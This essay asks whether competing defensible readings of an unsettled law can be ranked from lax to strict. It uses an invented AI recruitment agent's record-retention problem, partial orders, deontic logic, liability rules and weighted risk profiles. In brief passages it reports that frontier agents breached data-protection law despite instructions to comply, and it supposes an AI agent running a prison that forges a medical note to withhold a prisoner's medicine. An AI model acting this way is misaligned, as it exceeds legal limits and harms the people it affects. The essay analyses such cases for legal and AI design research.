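# Why competing readings of a law may have no single strictest one

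## Unsettled law and the advice to take the strictest reading

A law is unsettled when people who know it well disagree in good faith about what it requires. People who have to act before a court settles the question are often advised to follow the most restrictive interpretation. This advice assumes that the interpretations can be ranked from lax to strict, with a single strictest one. Lawyers and compliance officers have long worked with this assumption, but it has become more pressing as companies hand decisions with legal consequences to software.

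In an invented example, a company uses an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out computer tasks without step-by-step direction, to run its recruitment. The agent must decide how long to keep rejected applicants' CVs, interview notes and test scores. Under the statute, an employer shall keep such records "for as long as the hiring decision requires, and no longer". One regional appeals court has held that a decision stops requiring its records once the new employee has settled in, so employers must delete them within six months. A court in another region has held that the decision stays open while a rejected applicant can still complain to the employer, so employers may keep the records for up to twelve months. A group of employment lawyers argues that the decision requires the records for at least two years, because an applicant who suspects discrimination has that long to sue, and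 without the records nobody can show why the company chose as it did. On their reading, an employer who deletes the records sooner breaks the law. No court has ruled on their argument, and the courts of the company's own region have not ruled on the statute at all.

The text is vague, the courts that have looked at it disagree, and no court with authority over the company has ruled on it. Any one of these would leave the law unsettled. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of how law might guide the design of AI systems, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) trace much of the difficulty to lawyers and judges having to apply incomplete rules to situations that nobody anticipated. They also ask whose law applies to an AI system, since it might be the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects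 live. If some of the rejected applicants live in the six-month region and others in the twelve-month region, the agent may have to deal with both rulings in one folder.

A *reading* is a defensible interpretation of an unsettled legal rule. The case has three, which are the six-month reading, the twelve-month reading and the two-year reading. Readings must be defensible because otherwise the strictest interpretation of any rule could be an absurd one, such as that employers may not accept written applications at all. Luxi He and colleagues offer a usable test in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which borrows from legal interpretation to deal with ambiguous rules for AI systems. They picture a set of "reasonable interpreters", each of whom judges whether a sequence of an agent's actions complies with the rules. To count as reasonable, an interpreter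 must rely on the text of the rules, have some legal or practical support for the way of applying them, and reason without contradiction. If the reasonable interpreters reach widely different conclusions, the rules are probably under-specified, or else the test lets in too many interpreters. The remedies are to narrow the permissible methods of interpretation or to rewrite the rule. The recruitment agent cannot rewrite a statute, and all three readings would probably survive a fair amount of narrowing.

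### Law-following AI

A human records clerk would ask the legal department. An AI agent can do that too, but it would be much less useful if it had to ask every time. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want agents that can do most of this legal reasoning themselves. They propose designing AI agents, at least in high-stakes settings, to refuse illegal orders and illegal means. Such an agent is loyal to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, "but only within the bounds of the law". An "AI henchman", by contrast, obeys the law only as far as obedience serves the principal. Avoiding liability and following the law are therefore different aims, even where they lead to the same conduct.

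O'Keefe and colleagues want agents that read and apply laws in ordinary language, much as people do, rather than agents with a handful of statutes translated into code. They also want the law to impose duties on the agents directly. That last step is contested, and Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, critically examines both its legal foundations and whether engineers could build such agents. But the recruitment agent's problem arises however that dispute is settled. As *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out, agents that take consequential actions will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. At present they often violate it. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a 2026 report on tests in simulated businesses, describes agents with access to email, customer records and telephones that received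 ordinary-looking instructions which, in context, required a breach of the EU's data protection or AI legislation. It concludes that neither statutes nor explicit instructions to comply reliably constrained them.

The records case is a marginal example of what O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind. In the introduction to the web version of *Law-Following AI* (2025), they say the argument for their proposal is strongest where agents exercise government power, and they give central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law priority over niche areas. A private company's filing obligations involve neither government power nor those central areas of law. But the agent faces the same kind of uncertainty as a government agent would over a disputed search power, and the records case is easier to follow.

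### Choosing a reading by judgment or by prediction

In their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues leave open what a law-following agent should do when the law is unclear, and they consider two answers.

The agent might rely on its own considered judgment of the legal materials. But an agent reasoning from first principles could arrive at a radically unorthodox view of the law and act on it, and many agents doing so could unsettle the legal order. In some cases the law may also have no determinate answer, even for a perfect reasoner. The answer can also depend on the agent's interpretive method. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, raises the question of whether a law-following agent should be a textualist, who keeps to the words, or a purposivist, who asks what the rule is for. In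 the records case, a textualist might rely on the words "and no longer". A purposivist would first have to decide whether the statute exists to protect applicants' privacy or their ability to prove discrimination, and would reach a different answer in each case.

O'Keefe and colleagues find it more intuitively appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide and act accordingly. This ties the agent to a human institution that already has the job of resolving such disputes. But many rules that bind the executive branch will probably never come before a court in a form it can decide, so there is nothing to predict. A prediction can also be accurate for the wrong reasons. An agent that expected to win because it could bribe a judge, hide evidence or obtain a pardon would have learned nothing about whether its conduct was legal. O'Keefe and colleagues use the "Erie guess" as a model.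 United States federal courts must sometimes apply the law of a state, and when the state's own decisions are inconclusive, they estimate how its highest court would rule. They may not base that estimate on how easily a swing judge could be bribed, and an agent's predictions would need the same constraint.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the agent in the records case gives the six-month reading a 20% chance of prevailing in court, the twelve-month reading 45% and the two-year reading 35%. The twelve-month reading is the most likely to prevail, yet a court would more probably than not reject it. If the agent adopts it and keeps the records for ten months, it has a 45% chance of having acted lawfully. If it deletes them at five months, the chance rises to 65%, because the six-month and twelve-month readings both allow that. Predicting whether a particular action will turn out lawful therefore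 differs from predicting which reading will win, and it seems closer to what the agent needs to know. Deleting earlier does not reduce the remaining 35% risk, because under the two-year reading deletion at five months is as unlawful as deletion at ten.

O'Keefe and colleagues also ask when an agent may take an action that it predicts may be unlawful. Their answer, at least for some laws, is "probably not 'never'". People do not expect perfect compliance with every law, partly because it is hard to predict how a law will apply, and some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to evolve. In the web version, they recommend that law-following agents "should be permitted to run some amount of legal risk". Neither passage mentions strictest readings, but an agent that always took the strictest reading, if it could find one, would decline nearly all legal risk from unclear law, which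 is more caution than proponents of law-following agents ask for.

### Why the strictest reading appeals

Judgment and prediction are both difficult for the agent and hard for an outsider to check. Taking the strictest reading seems much easier to do and to check, partly because the agent doesn't have to estimate probabilities. It also seems safe, since anyone who meets the strictest demand has presumably met the milder ones too, whichever reading a court eventually adopts.

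The advice also seems hard to abuse. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that someone has to be able to tell an agent making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation from one that is rationalising. Under either of the other methods, a principal who wants a lax answer can push the agent towards a lax argument, but an agent bound to the strictest reading would not act on it.

Companies already adopt a version of the rule. The Responsible Business Alliance (RBA) is an industry body whose standards began with electronics manufacturers and have spread to many other industries. Version 8.0 of its *Code of Conduct* took effect in January 2024. The memory-chip maker Kioxia reproduces the relevant sentence in its own supply-chain code: where the code and the applicable law differ, "the RBA defines conformance as meeting the strictest requirements". AMD's *Supplier Code of Conduct* contains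 almost the same words. Both companies also require their suppliers to pass the code on to their own suppliers, so the rule extends far down the supply chain.

The clause, however, compares a private code with the law, and each presumably has a known content. If the code caps the working week at 60 hours and national law caps it at 48, the strictest requirement is clearly 48. The drafters also ruled out the case in which one standard requires what the other forbids, by stating in the preceding sentence that complying with the code can never violate the law. A company facing rival readings of a statute cannot rule out conflicts between them this way.

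For AI systems, the closest published guidance seems to concern instructions rather than law. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tells Claude in the document it calls a constitution to be warier of instructions that unlock behaviour than of instructions that ask for more caution. If a business that deploys Claude has allowed it to curse, and a message of doubtful origin asks it not to, Claude can simply stop cursing. Claude would honour that request even from an ordinary user, so a forger gains nothing by faking it. This is the "hard to abuse" argument, and it works here because not cursing wrongs nobody. Anthropic warns against generalising it in the same document, writing that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". The Lawfare proceedings give a graver example from the law of war, in which an autonomous weapon that interprets the rules too cautiously may refuse to engage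 a lawful target and leave the soldiers who rely on it exposed.

### Total orders and partial orders

These objections concern the drawbacks of strictness. A more basic problem is that there may be no single strictest reading. Two terms from mathematics help explain why.

A *partial order* on a collection is a relation, written x ≤ y, that meets three conditions. Every item x satisfies x ≤ x. If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z. If x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x and y are the same item. A *total order* is a partial order in which, for any x and y, either x ≤ y or y ≤ x. Two items are *incomparable* when neither x ≤ y nor y ≤ x holds.

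Lengths form a total order, meaning that for any two lengths, either they are equal or one is greater. Calendar dates and words in a dictionary are also totally ordered. Boxes form a partial order that is not total if x ≤ y means that box x fits inside box y or has exactly its dimensions. A shoebox fits inside a removal crate, so those two can be compared. But a flat carton measuring 40 by 30 by 5 centimetres and a cube with 20-centimetre sides are incomparable, because neither fits inside the other. Measuring them more carefully will not change this, and being incomparable does not make them "about the same size". Family descent is also a partial order, in which a grandmother comes before her granddaughter but neither of two cousins comes before the other.

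A finite collection with a total order always has a top item, but one with a partial order may not. If the removal crate can hold all the other boxes, it is the largest, even though neither the carton nor the cube fits inside the other. Without the crate, there may be no largest box, only several that don't fit inside any other. So the advice to take the strictest reading requires only that one reading be at least as strict as each of the others, even if some of those others can't be compared.

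In the records case, the six-month reading is stricter than the twelve-month reading in any ordinary sense of the word. The two-year reading is harder to place. A company that wants to keep applicants' data for its own purposes could call it the strictest, since it alone imposes a duty to preserve records for a fixed time. A company with something to hide about its hiring could call the six-month reading the strictest and feel justified in deleting the evidence. Each would be following the advice. Whether one of them is wrong about which reading is strictest depends on whether any two readings can be ranked by strictness, as any two objects can be ranked by length, or whether some pairs have no ranking.

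## Comparing readings by what they permit

The simplest way to compare two readings is by what they allow. The *permitted set* of a reading X, written P(X), is the set of all courses of action that X allows. Reading X is *stricter* than reading Y if Y permits everything X permits and something more, that is, if P(X) ⊂ P(Y). Anyone who complies with the stricter reading therefore also complies with the laxer one.

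By this definition, the six-month reading of the recruitment statute is stricter than the twelve-month reading, since an employer who deletes within six months also deletes within twelve. The two-year reading is neither stricter nor laxer than the other two, because it permits deletion after thirty months, which they forbid, and forbids deletion after three months, which they permit. So none of the three readings is the strictest.

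Inclusion meets the three conditions for a partial order if readings with the same permitted set count as one. Two courts that allow exactly the same conduct for different reasons therefore share a reading. The comparison with boxes still applies, except that the strictest reading is the smallest box, the one that fits inside all the others.

The idea of a permitted set comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which takes its name from a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describe the standard account, in which something is obligatory if it holds in every world where people meet all their obligations, and permitted if it holds in at least one such world. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0*, which defines a standard format for legal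 rules that computers can process, uses the same definitions with "legal states" in place of these worlds. A reading of a statute then amounts to a view about which states are legal.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, used inclusion to compare rules that a designer imposes on robots or programs to stop them getting in each other's way. They looked for the least restrictive rule that would still do this, which is at the opposite end of the order from the strictest. They noted that there may be several least restrictive rules, and that choosing among them may require a criterion from outside the order.

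### Four readings of one storage rule

Readings can also partly overlap. Suppose the same company records its video interviews, a separate rule governs how long it stores the recordings, and four readings of that rule are defensible.

| Reading | What it demands | Storage times it permits |
|---|---|---|
| A | Delete within 30 days | 0 to 30 days |
| B | Delete within 90 days | 0 to 90 days |
| C | Keep for at least 365 days | 365 days or more |
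| D | Keep for at least 20 days, so that applicants can ask for a copy, and delete within 60 | 20 to 60 days |

A and D are each stricter than B because their ranges lie inside B's. A and D are incomparable with each other, because deletion on day 10 complies with A but violates D, while deletion on day 45 complies with D but violates A. C shares no storage time with the other three, so it is incomparable with all of them.

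If only A and B were defensible, A would be the strictest reading and the usual advice would work. If D is also defensible, the advice can lead a company into a breach. A compliance officer who picks A because it has the lowest limit might delete a recording on day 5, which D forbids. An officer who picks D because it makes two demands rather than one might delete it on day 50, which A forbids. The company can still comply with all three readings by storing the recording for 20 to 30 days.

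The *overlap* of several readings is the set of courses of action that all of them permit. An overlap always exists, although it may be empty, but a strictest reading exists exactly when the overlap is the permitted set of one of the readings. If a reading S is at least as strict as all the others, its permitted set P(S) lies inside each of theirs, so the overlap is P(S). Conversely, if the overlap is P(S), then P(S) lies inside every other permitted set, so S is the strictest. The overlap of A, B and D is 20 to 30 days, which is not the permitted set of any of them, so none of the three is the strictest. The company can still comply with all three by staying within that range, although nobody believes that range to be the law.

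The overlap also leaves the company to choose when to delete. Deleting on day 20 is better for the applicants' privacy, but waiting until day 30 gives them longer to ask for a copy. The three readings do not settle which is better, so the company needs an outside criterion, as Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's designer does.

When C is also defensible, the overlap is empty. Readings like C are plausible because many laws require people to keep records. *Laws Imposing Preservation Obligations* (David, 2010), a memorandum published by the US federal courts, counts over 5,000 references to record keeping in the Code of Federal Regulations alone. All fifty states also have record-keeping statutes, and cities add their own rules, such as Berkeley's for taxi drivers.

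### Prohibitions and duties to act

Readings that only set an upper limit on the same quantity always form a total order, because any two limits are either equal or one is lower. Many familiar laws, such as those on speed or working hours, set limits like this, which may be why people think of strictness as a single scale. Readings that only set a lower limit also form a total order, and the one with the highest minimum is the strictest. The ranking fails when some readings set a maximum and others a minimum.

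Readings of a prohibition can also be incomparable, with neither stricter than the other. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) mentions the old puzzle of whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under an ordinance that bans vehicles from a park. A reading that bans ambulances is stricter than an otherwise identical reading that lets them in. But suppose one reading bans everything with an engine and another bans everything with wheels. The engine reading admits bicycles and bans snowmobiles, and the wheels reading does the reverse, so neither is stricter. A visitor on foot still complies with both. If the readings only forbid acts, a person who does none of those acts complies with every reading, so the overlap in what they permit cannot be empty.

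When a law requires action, doing nothing may not satisfy every reading of it. In one of Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's examples, robots move between stations on a circular track. A law that makes every robot move constantly clockwise prevents all collisions and lets each robot reach any station, and so does a law that makes every robot move constantly anticlockwise. Neither law is stricter than the other, no robot can obey both, and a robot that stands still obeys neither.

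Logically, a duty is a kind of prohibition. In the LegalRuleML specification, forbidding something means making its opposite obligatory, so a duty to keep a recording is a ban on not keeping it. Adding a duty to a reading therefore makes it stricter, as adding a ban does, and D is stricter than a rule that only says "delete within 60 days". It is also not always clear which demands are duties, since A's ban on storing a recording after day 30 is equally a command to delete it by then. The important question is whether one available course of action meets all the demands. Immediate deletion does when every reading sets a maximum storage period, but not when C sets a minimum of a year.

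Widening the definition of a single word can also make a law stricter in some respects and more permissive in others. *Lex minus dixit quam voluit, lex magis dixit quam voluit* (Boella, Governatori and colleagues, 2010) formalises two Roman maxims, that a law said less than it meant and that it said more than it meant. Its framework separates norms that define concepts from norms that regulate conduct, and lets judges revise the definitions within limits. The effect of a wider definition depends on where the word appears. Suppose a park bans vehicles from its lawns and reserves a lakeside track for them. If "vehicle" comes to include bicycles, cyclists lose the lawns and gain the track. The wide and narrow readings are therefore incomparable in strictness, although one is broader than the other.

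### Counting the options

If inclusion leaves some pairs unranked, one might rank readings by how many options each permits. In whole days, A permits 31 storage times, from 0 to 30, while D permits 41 and B permits 91. By this measure, A is the strictest of the three.

But the count depends on how one describes the actions. Suppose the interview platform can delete a recording at any hour during the first seven days, and the recording then moves to an archive that deletes once a day. If each hour counts as a separate option, A permits 168 options in the first week and 24 more up to day 30, for a total of 192. D still permits 41, so it now seems far stricter than A, although neither the law nor the readings have changed. Counting also makes C the laxest reading, because it sets no last day for deletion, even though it forbids deletion for a whole year. If the company's storage contract ends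 on day 400, C permits only 36 options and falls between A and D in the whole-day count.

Measuring the length of each range doesn't solve this. A's range is 30 days long and D's is 40, but comparing them by length assumes that a permitted day in the first week is worth as much as one in the eighth. That assumption may be sensible, but it is a judgment about what matters to the company or the applicants, and it doesn't follow from the readings.

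Redescribing the same actions doesn't change whether one reading's permitted set lies inside another's. If "delete on day 3" is split into 24 hourly options, and the readings treat the hours alike, every permitted set that contained day 3 now contains the same 24 options, so a set that lay inside another still does. Inclusion does depend on which actions are available. If the archive could delete only on day 30 or day 60, A would permit one of those dates and D both, so A would be stricter than D. But in that case the company would have fewer options, rather than the same options described differently.

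Some work on automated regulation combines relations like inclusion with scores. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) records whether one norm is more general than another and whether two norms are incompatible or interchangeable. These relations rule out inconsistent sets of norms but do not determine which set to adopt, so the method also weighs norms by other criteria, including their cost and associated moral values.

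### Doing only what every reading permits

A defender of the usual advice can stop looking for a strictest reading and instead recommend doing only what every reading permits. This is a better rule. It needs no ranking, so it still applies when readings such as A and D are incomparable. If the list of readings includes the one a court eventually adopts, conduct that follows the rule will turn out to have been lawful. Like the original advice, it doesn't require the agent to estimate how a court will decide.

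Sartor (2023) makes this idea precise in *Interpretation, Argumentation, and the Determinacy of Law*. A claim is *justified* if an undefeated argument supports it however one resolves the open conflicts between interpretations. It is *merely defensible* if this is true under some resolutions but not others. Sartor's example is a British case, *Dunnachie v Kingston-upon-Hull City Council*, in which an unfairly dismissed employee sought compensation for humiliation and distress. Under the statute, the tribunal must have regard to the employee's "loss", which might mean only financial loss or might include injured feelings. A worker who asks only for lost money has a justified claim because both readings support it, so the tribunal can grant it without deciding what "loss" means.

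The rule works just as well for an employer who wants to settle the whole dispute, since both readings allow the employer to pay for injured feelings voluntarily. It does not work for a tribunal that has to rule on the claim, because the tribunal must ignore injured feelings on the financial reading and consider them on the wider one. So whether any course satisfies both readings can depend on who has to act.

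*A cross-domain empirical study and legal evaluation* (Gordon and Breaux, 2013) describes a similar procedure from software engineering, "requirements water marking", which merges the laws of several jurisdictions into a single high or low standard of care. The procedure cut the number of requirements a company had to meet by 76% in a case study of data breach notification laws from eight US jurisdictions, and by 15% for medical record retention laws from four jurisdictions. These reductions don't show that one jurisdiction was the strictest throughout, because a merged standard could take its deadline from one law and its list of people to notify from another. The procedure also identifies potential conflicts, which the company must then deal with itself.

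The guarantee depends on which readings are on the list. Adding a reading can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it, so a reading backed by a barely defensible argument can rule out a storage time just as one backed by an appeals court ruling can. If C stays on the list, the company has no safe storage time. If C is removed, 25 days looks safe but will prove unlawful if C prevails. Someone has to decide how weak an argument must be before its reading is dropped, and that decision brings back the probability estimates the rule was supposed to avoid. *Deontic Defeasible Reasoning in Legal Interpretation* (Rotolo, Governatori and Sartor, 2015) uses logic to distinguish the claim that a text *ought* to have a certain interpretation from the claim that it *may* have it, but the logic does not determine how strong an argument for "may" has to be.

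A list of readings can also be too short because nobody compiled it carefully. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* warns that a language model asked for the meaning of a contested legal word, such as "landscaping", may present one reading as fact and omit its rivals. An agent that relied on such an answer could comply with every reading it knew of and still break the law.

Even when the readings overlap in what they permit, the overlap may be of little use. If the company's second-round interviewers need to watch the recordings on day 45, the range from 20 to 30 days does not help them. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call a law "useful" only if it keeps agents out of unsafe situations and still lets them reach their goals. The rule "do only what every reading permits" covers the legal counterpart of safety but not the goals.

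The company can often avoid the difficulty by never recording the interviews. It then has nothing to delete or keep, and it complies with all four readings, including C. This is no longer possible once a recording exists, and it was never possible for CVs that applicants send in unasked. The rule therefore works best before an optional activity begins, and worst for someone already under a duty they did not choose.

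### When no course satisfies every reading

With A, B, C and D all on the list, every storage time violates at least one reading. Formal models often exclude this situation for a single body of rules. *Big, but not unruly* (2014) represents norms as the set of actions forbidden to each agent in each state, and requires that every agent always have at least one legal action. Standard deontic logic similarly requires that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Each of the four readings meets these conditions by itself, but the four combined do not. If no state is legal under all the readings, any statement is trivially true of every state that is, so deleting the recording and keeping it are both obligatory, and nothing is permitted. The combined rule may sound cautious, but it gives the company no guidance.

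Another response is that if neither of two opposed duties prevails, neither binds, so both courses are permitted. Governatori and Mullins discuss this option in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*. Such permissions can have further legal effects, because other rules can depend on what is permitted. Governatori and Rotolo (2023), in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, illustrate this with the *Sea-Watch 3*, a ship carrying migrants rescued at sea. The Italian government barred it from Italian ports in 2019, but its captain, Carola Rackete, entered Lampedusa anyway, arguing that the international law of the sea required it. A judge later agreed that international law took priority. Governatori and Rotolo ask what would follow if neither norm had priority. If the ship were permitted not to carry out the rescue, and a further rule made it a crime to force people to do what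 they may lawfully refuse, then an official who compelled the rescue would be a criminal. They think it wrong to derive a punishment from an unresolved conflict, and their logic blocks such permissions where criminal liability depends on them.

For the interview recordings, this response would let the company choose any storage time that at least one reading allows. It could delete them on day 1, relying on A, or keep them for ten years, relying on C. A company looking for the most cautious course would then be free to do nearly anything. However, no reading allows deletion between day 91 and day 364, so a company that compromised between A and C by keeping its recordings for 200 days would break the law under every reading.

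Most formal work on legal interpretation deals with conflicts by choosing among the readings. The LegalRuleML specification can store rival interpretations of a text as mutually exclusive "Alternatives". Robaldo and Adebayo (2021), in *Compliance checking in reified I/O logic via SHACL*, hold that inconsistent interpretations must coexist in a computer's legal knowledge base until an authority decides between them. The system can reason about compliance only after choosing some interpretations and discarding those that conflict with them, perhaps by ranking the authorities behind each. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) suggests that a data-sharing system could hold several interpretations and select one for each request, for example according to which organisation is responsible for the data. *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*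 (2021) argues that rule-following AI should act on the interpretation with the best arguments behind it. All of these proposals rank readings by something other than strictness.

Under Robaldo and Adebayo's approach, the company would keep either readings A, B and D, which together leave 20 to 30 days, or C alone, which leaves a year or more. Deleting on day 25 complies with three readings and storing for 400 days complies with only one, but counting readings is no better a way to choose than counting options. If the lawyers who support C disagreed about whether the year runs from the interview or from the hiring decision, C would become two readings but would be no more likely to prevail. To choose sensibly, the company would need to know how likely each reading is to prevail, what sanction would follow a mistake and who would bear the loss. The permitted sets don't contain this information.

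## Comparing courses of action by who could lose, how much and how likely

A *risk profile* lists the possible losses from a course of action, such as deleting on day 25, and shows who would bear each loss, how large it would be and how likely. A reading's permitted set doesn't include this information, so two lawyers who agree completely about what each reading permits can still disagree about which course is the most cautious.

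### Who bears the loss

An AI agent has no money to lose and cannot go to prison. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) points out that the law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so they currently have no legal duty to follow the law. When an agent gets the law wrong, the loss falls on its principal, its developer or anyone else the mistake affects.

The principal is the party most obviously at risk of loss. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) treats the common law of agency as a list of harms that designers of AI agents should prevent. Under that law, an agent's acts can change its principal's legal position towards third parties. Air Canada, for example, had to answer for its customer-service software's promise to a passenger of a price that the airline did not want to offer. Several scholars would go further and apply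 a version of *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work even if the employer was careful. O'Keefe and colleagues support such proposals but doubt that they are enough, and add that using an agent willing to break the law may already count as negligence to some extent.

Employer-style liability is harder to justify when an agent does something much worse than anyone told it to do. Lawfare's workshop proceedings suggest that it may be unjust to hold the principal fully responsible if an AI system uses criminal means to carry out a harmless command. Scholars call this the responsibility gap. If the law doesn't hold the principal liable, the victim bears the loss unless the developer pays.

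The law on developers is changing quickly. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns a chatbot that allegedly caused a teenager's suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida had sued it in June. According to Tech Policy Press, their allegations include that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

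The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault when a defect causes death, injury, or damage to property or private data. It does not by itself compensate people for purely financial loss, invasions of privacy or discrimination. These are the main harms that rejected job applicants face, so applicants would have to rely on other laws.

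The EU's AI Act also imposes duties, but divides them among the companies that provide models, those that build systems on them and those that deploy the systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that agents worsen this problem of "many hands" because each company depends on information that the others hold. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

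A legally liable party may pass its loss on to an insurer. Developers and deployers of AI systems already carry insurance against third-party claims. According to Lawfare, liability then makes them more careful only if insurers can price the risks accurately or push customers to reduce them. Insurers do not seem to have managed this in cybersecurity, and it is too early to tell whether new AI insurance policies will do better. A firm with too few assets to pay a large judgment, which lawyers call judgment-proof, may need no insurance however clear its liability.

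Governments can often avoid paying damages for harm they cause. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with a state prisoner who must take a medicine every day for a month or suffer permanent damage to his eyesight. A warden who wants to punish him forges a physician's note, and the prison pharmacy withholds the medicine. The state itself is immune from suit, but the prisoner can sue the warden under section 1983, a federal statute that lets people claim damages from officials who violate their constitutional rights. States commonly *indemnify* their officials, meaning they agree to pay such damages for them, so the prisoner will probably receive money. If an AI agent runs the prison and forges the same note, the prisoner has nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under section 1983 and the medical staff acted on a false note. The state then has no official to indemnify, and the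 prisoner bears the whole loss.

### How developers treat their own exposure

Developers can influence whose losses their agents take into account. O'Keefe and colleagues note that AI companies already train their systems to avoid actions that would expose the companies or their customers to unnecessary legal liability. An agent trained this way may be cautious about losses to the developer but not about losses to anyone else.

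OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, lists three goals: to release models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm to users or others, and to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, adds that these goals should help settle cases in which it is unclear how the document applies. An unsettled law could easily produce such a case, and the relevant goals would then include both protecting the company legally and keeping other people safe.

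OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. It announced five underlying values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Protecting the company from lawsuits is not one of them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm involves respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, while care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The new list may not change how models behave. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in both philosophy and practice.

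*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, addresses the question more directly. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh, as one consideration among others, the legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's conduct could cause the company, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight. Neither company publishes a figure for how much a loss to itself should count compared with the same loss to a stranger.

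### Risk profiles and dominance

Suppose the recruiting company is choosing whether to delete its interview recordings after 25 days, 60 days or a year. All four readings from the storage example are still defensible. The company's lawyers give reading A (delete within 30 days) a 10% chance of prevailing, B (delete within 90 days) 40%, C (keep for at least a year) 20% and D (keep for 20 to 60 days) 30%. They expect a $50,000 fine for any breach and assume for now that the regulator always imposes it. The *expected sanction* is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the company has to pay it.

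Deleting the recordings after 25 days breaches only C, so the expected sanction is 20% of $50,000, or $10,000. But most complaints from applicants arrive in the second month, and the company expects to pay another $30,000 in settlements if it no longer has the recordings to defend itself, for a total expected loss of $40,000. Keeping the recordings for 60 days breaches A and C, for an expected sanction of $15,000, but the company can still defend itself. Keeping them for a year breaches A, B and D, for an expected sanction of $40,000, and secure storage costs another $10,000.

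Applicants mainly risk a leak. The risk is small if the company deletes their data early, larger once second-round interviewers have made copies, and larger still after a year in an archive. The developer of the company's AI agent expects a few claims in any case, and more if the data stays archived for a year. The figures in the table are invented and are in thousands of dollars.

| Course of action | Readings breached | Company | Applicants | Developer |
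|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete after 25 days | C | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Keep for 60 days | A, C | 15 | 30 | 5 |
| Keep for a year | A, B, D | 50 | 40 | 20 |

One course of action *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Deleting the recordings after 25 days dominates keeping them for a year, because all three parties lose more if the company keeps them for a year. Keeping them for a year is also worse than keeping them for 60 days in every column. Nobody who cares about these losses has a reason to keep the recordings for a year, whichever party they care about most.

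The two shorter periods are incomparable because the company loses less if it keeps the recordings for 60 days, while applicants lose less if it deletes them after 25. The developer loses the same amount either way. An agent that served only its principal would therefore choose 60 days, and one that protected only applicants would choose 25. An agent that protected only its developer would have no reason to prefer either.

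Dominance depends on which losses go into the profile. If the company counted fines but left out settlements, its loss would be 10 if it deleted the recordings after 25 days and 15 if it deleted them after 60. Deleting after 25 days would then be better for both the company and the applicants, so it would dominate deleting after 60. If instead recordings kept for a year helped many applicants prove discrimination, and this cut their expected loss from 40 to 5, keeping the recordings for a year would no longer be dominated, and all three courses would be incomparable. An agent that leaves out a kind of loss can therefore find a clear ranking among courses that would be incomparable if it counted that loss.

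### Choosing the weights

One can rank these courses of action by giving each party's losses a weight and adding them up. Any set of weights produces a ranking, though some courses may tie. With equal weights, the total is 55 for deleting the recordings after 25 days, 50 for keeping them for 60 days and 110 for keeping them for a year, so keeping them for 60 days is best.

But the result depends on the weights. Let *w* be the weight on applicants' losses, with the other two weights fixed at 1. The total for 25 days is 45 + 10*w*, and the total for 60 days is 20 + 30*w*. The totals are equal when 25 = 20*w*, so *w* = 1.25. If a dollar lost by an applicant counts for more than $1.25 lost by the company, deleting after 25 days becomes best.

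There are reasonable arguments for giving more weight to either side's losses. Applicants are usually poorer than the company, so the same loss hurts them more, and they did not choose its storage policy. But agents are supposed to serve their principals. Desai and Riedl want human agents' duty of loyalty to inform how engineers train AI agents, which would presumably raise the weight on the principal's losses. Some participants in the Cambridge workshop preferred systems that would have to balance duties to many stakeholders, perhaps including the general public.

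The weights also depend on the units. If the applicants' column were measured in people whose recordings leaked rather than in dollars, equal weights would mean that one person's leaked recording matters as much as a thousand dollars, which may be far too much or too little. Changing the units does not affect dominance, because it rescales a column without changing the order of its values.

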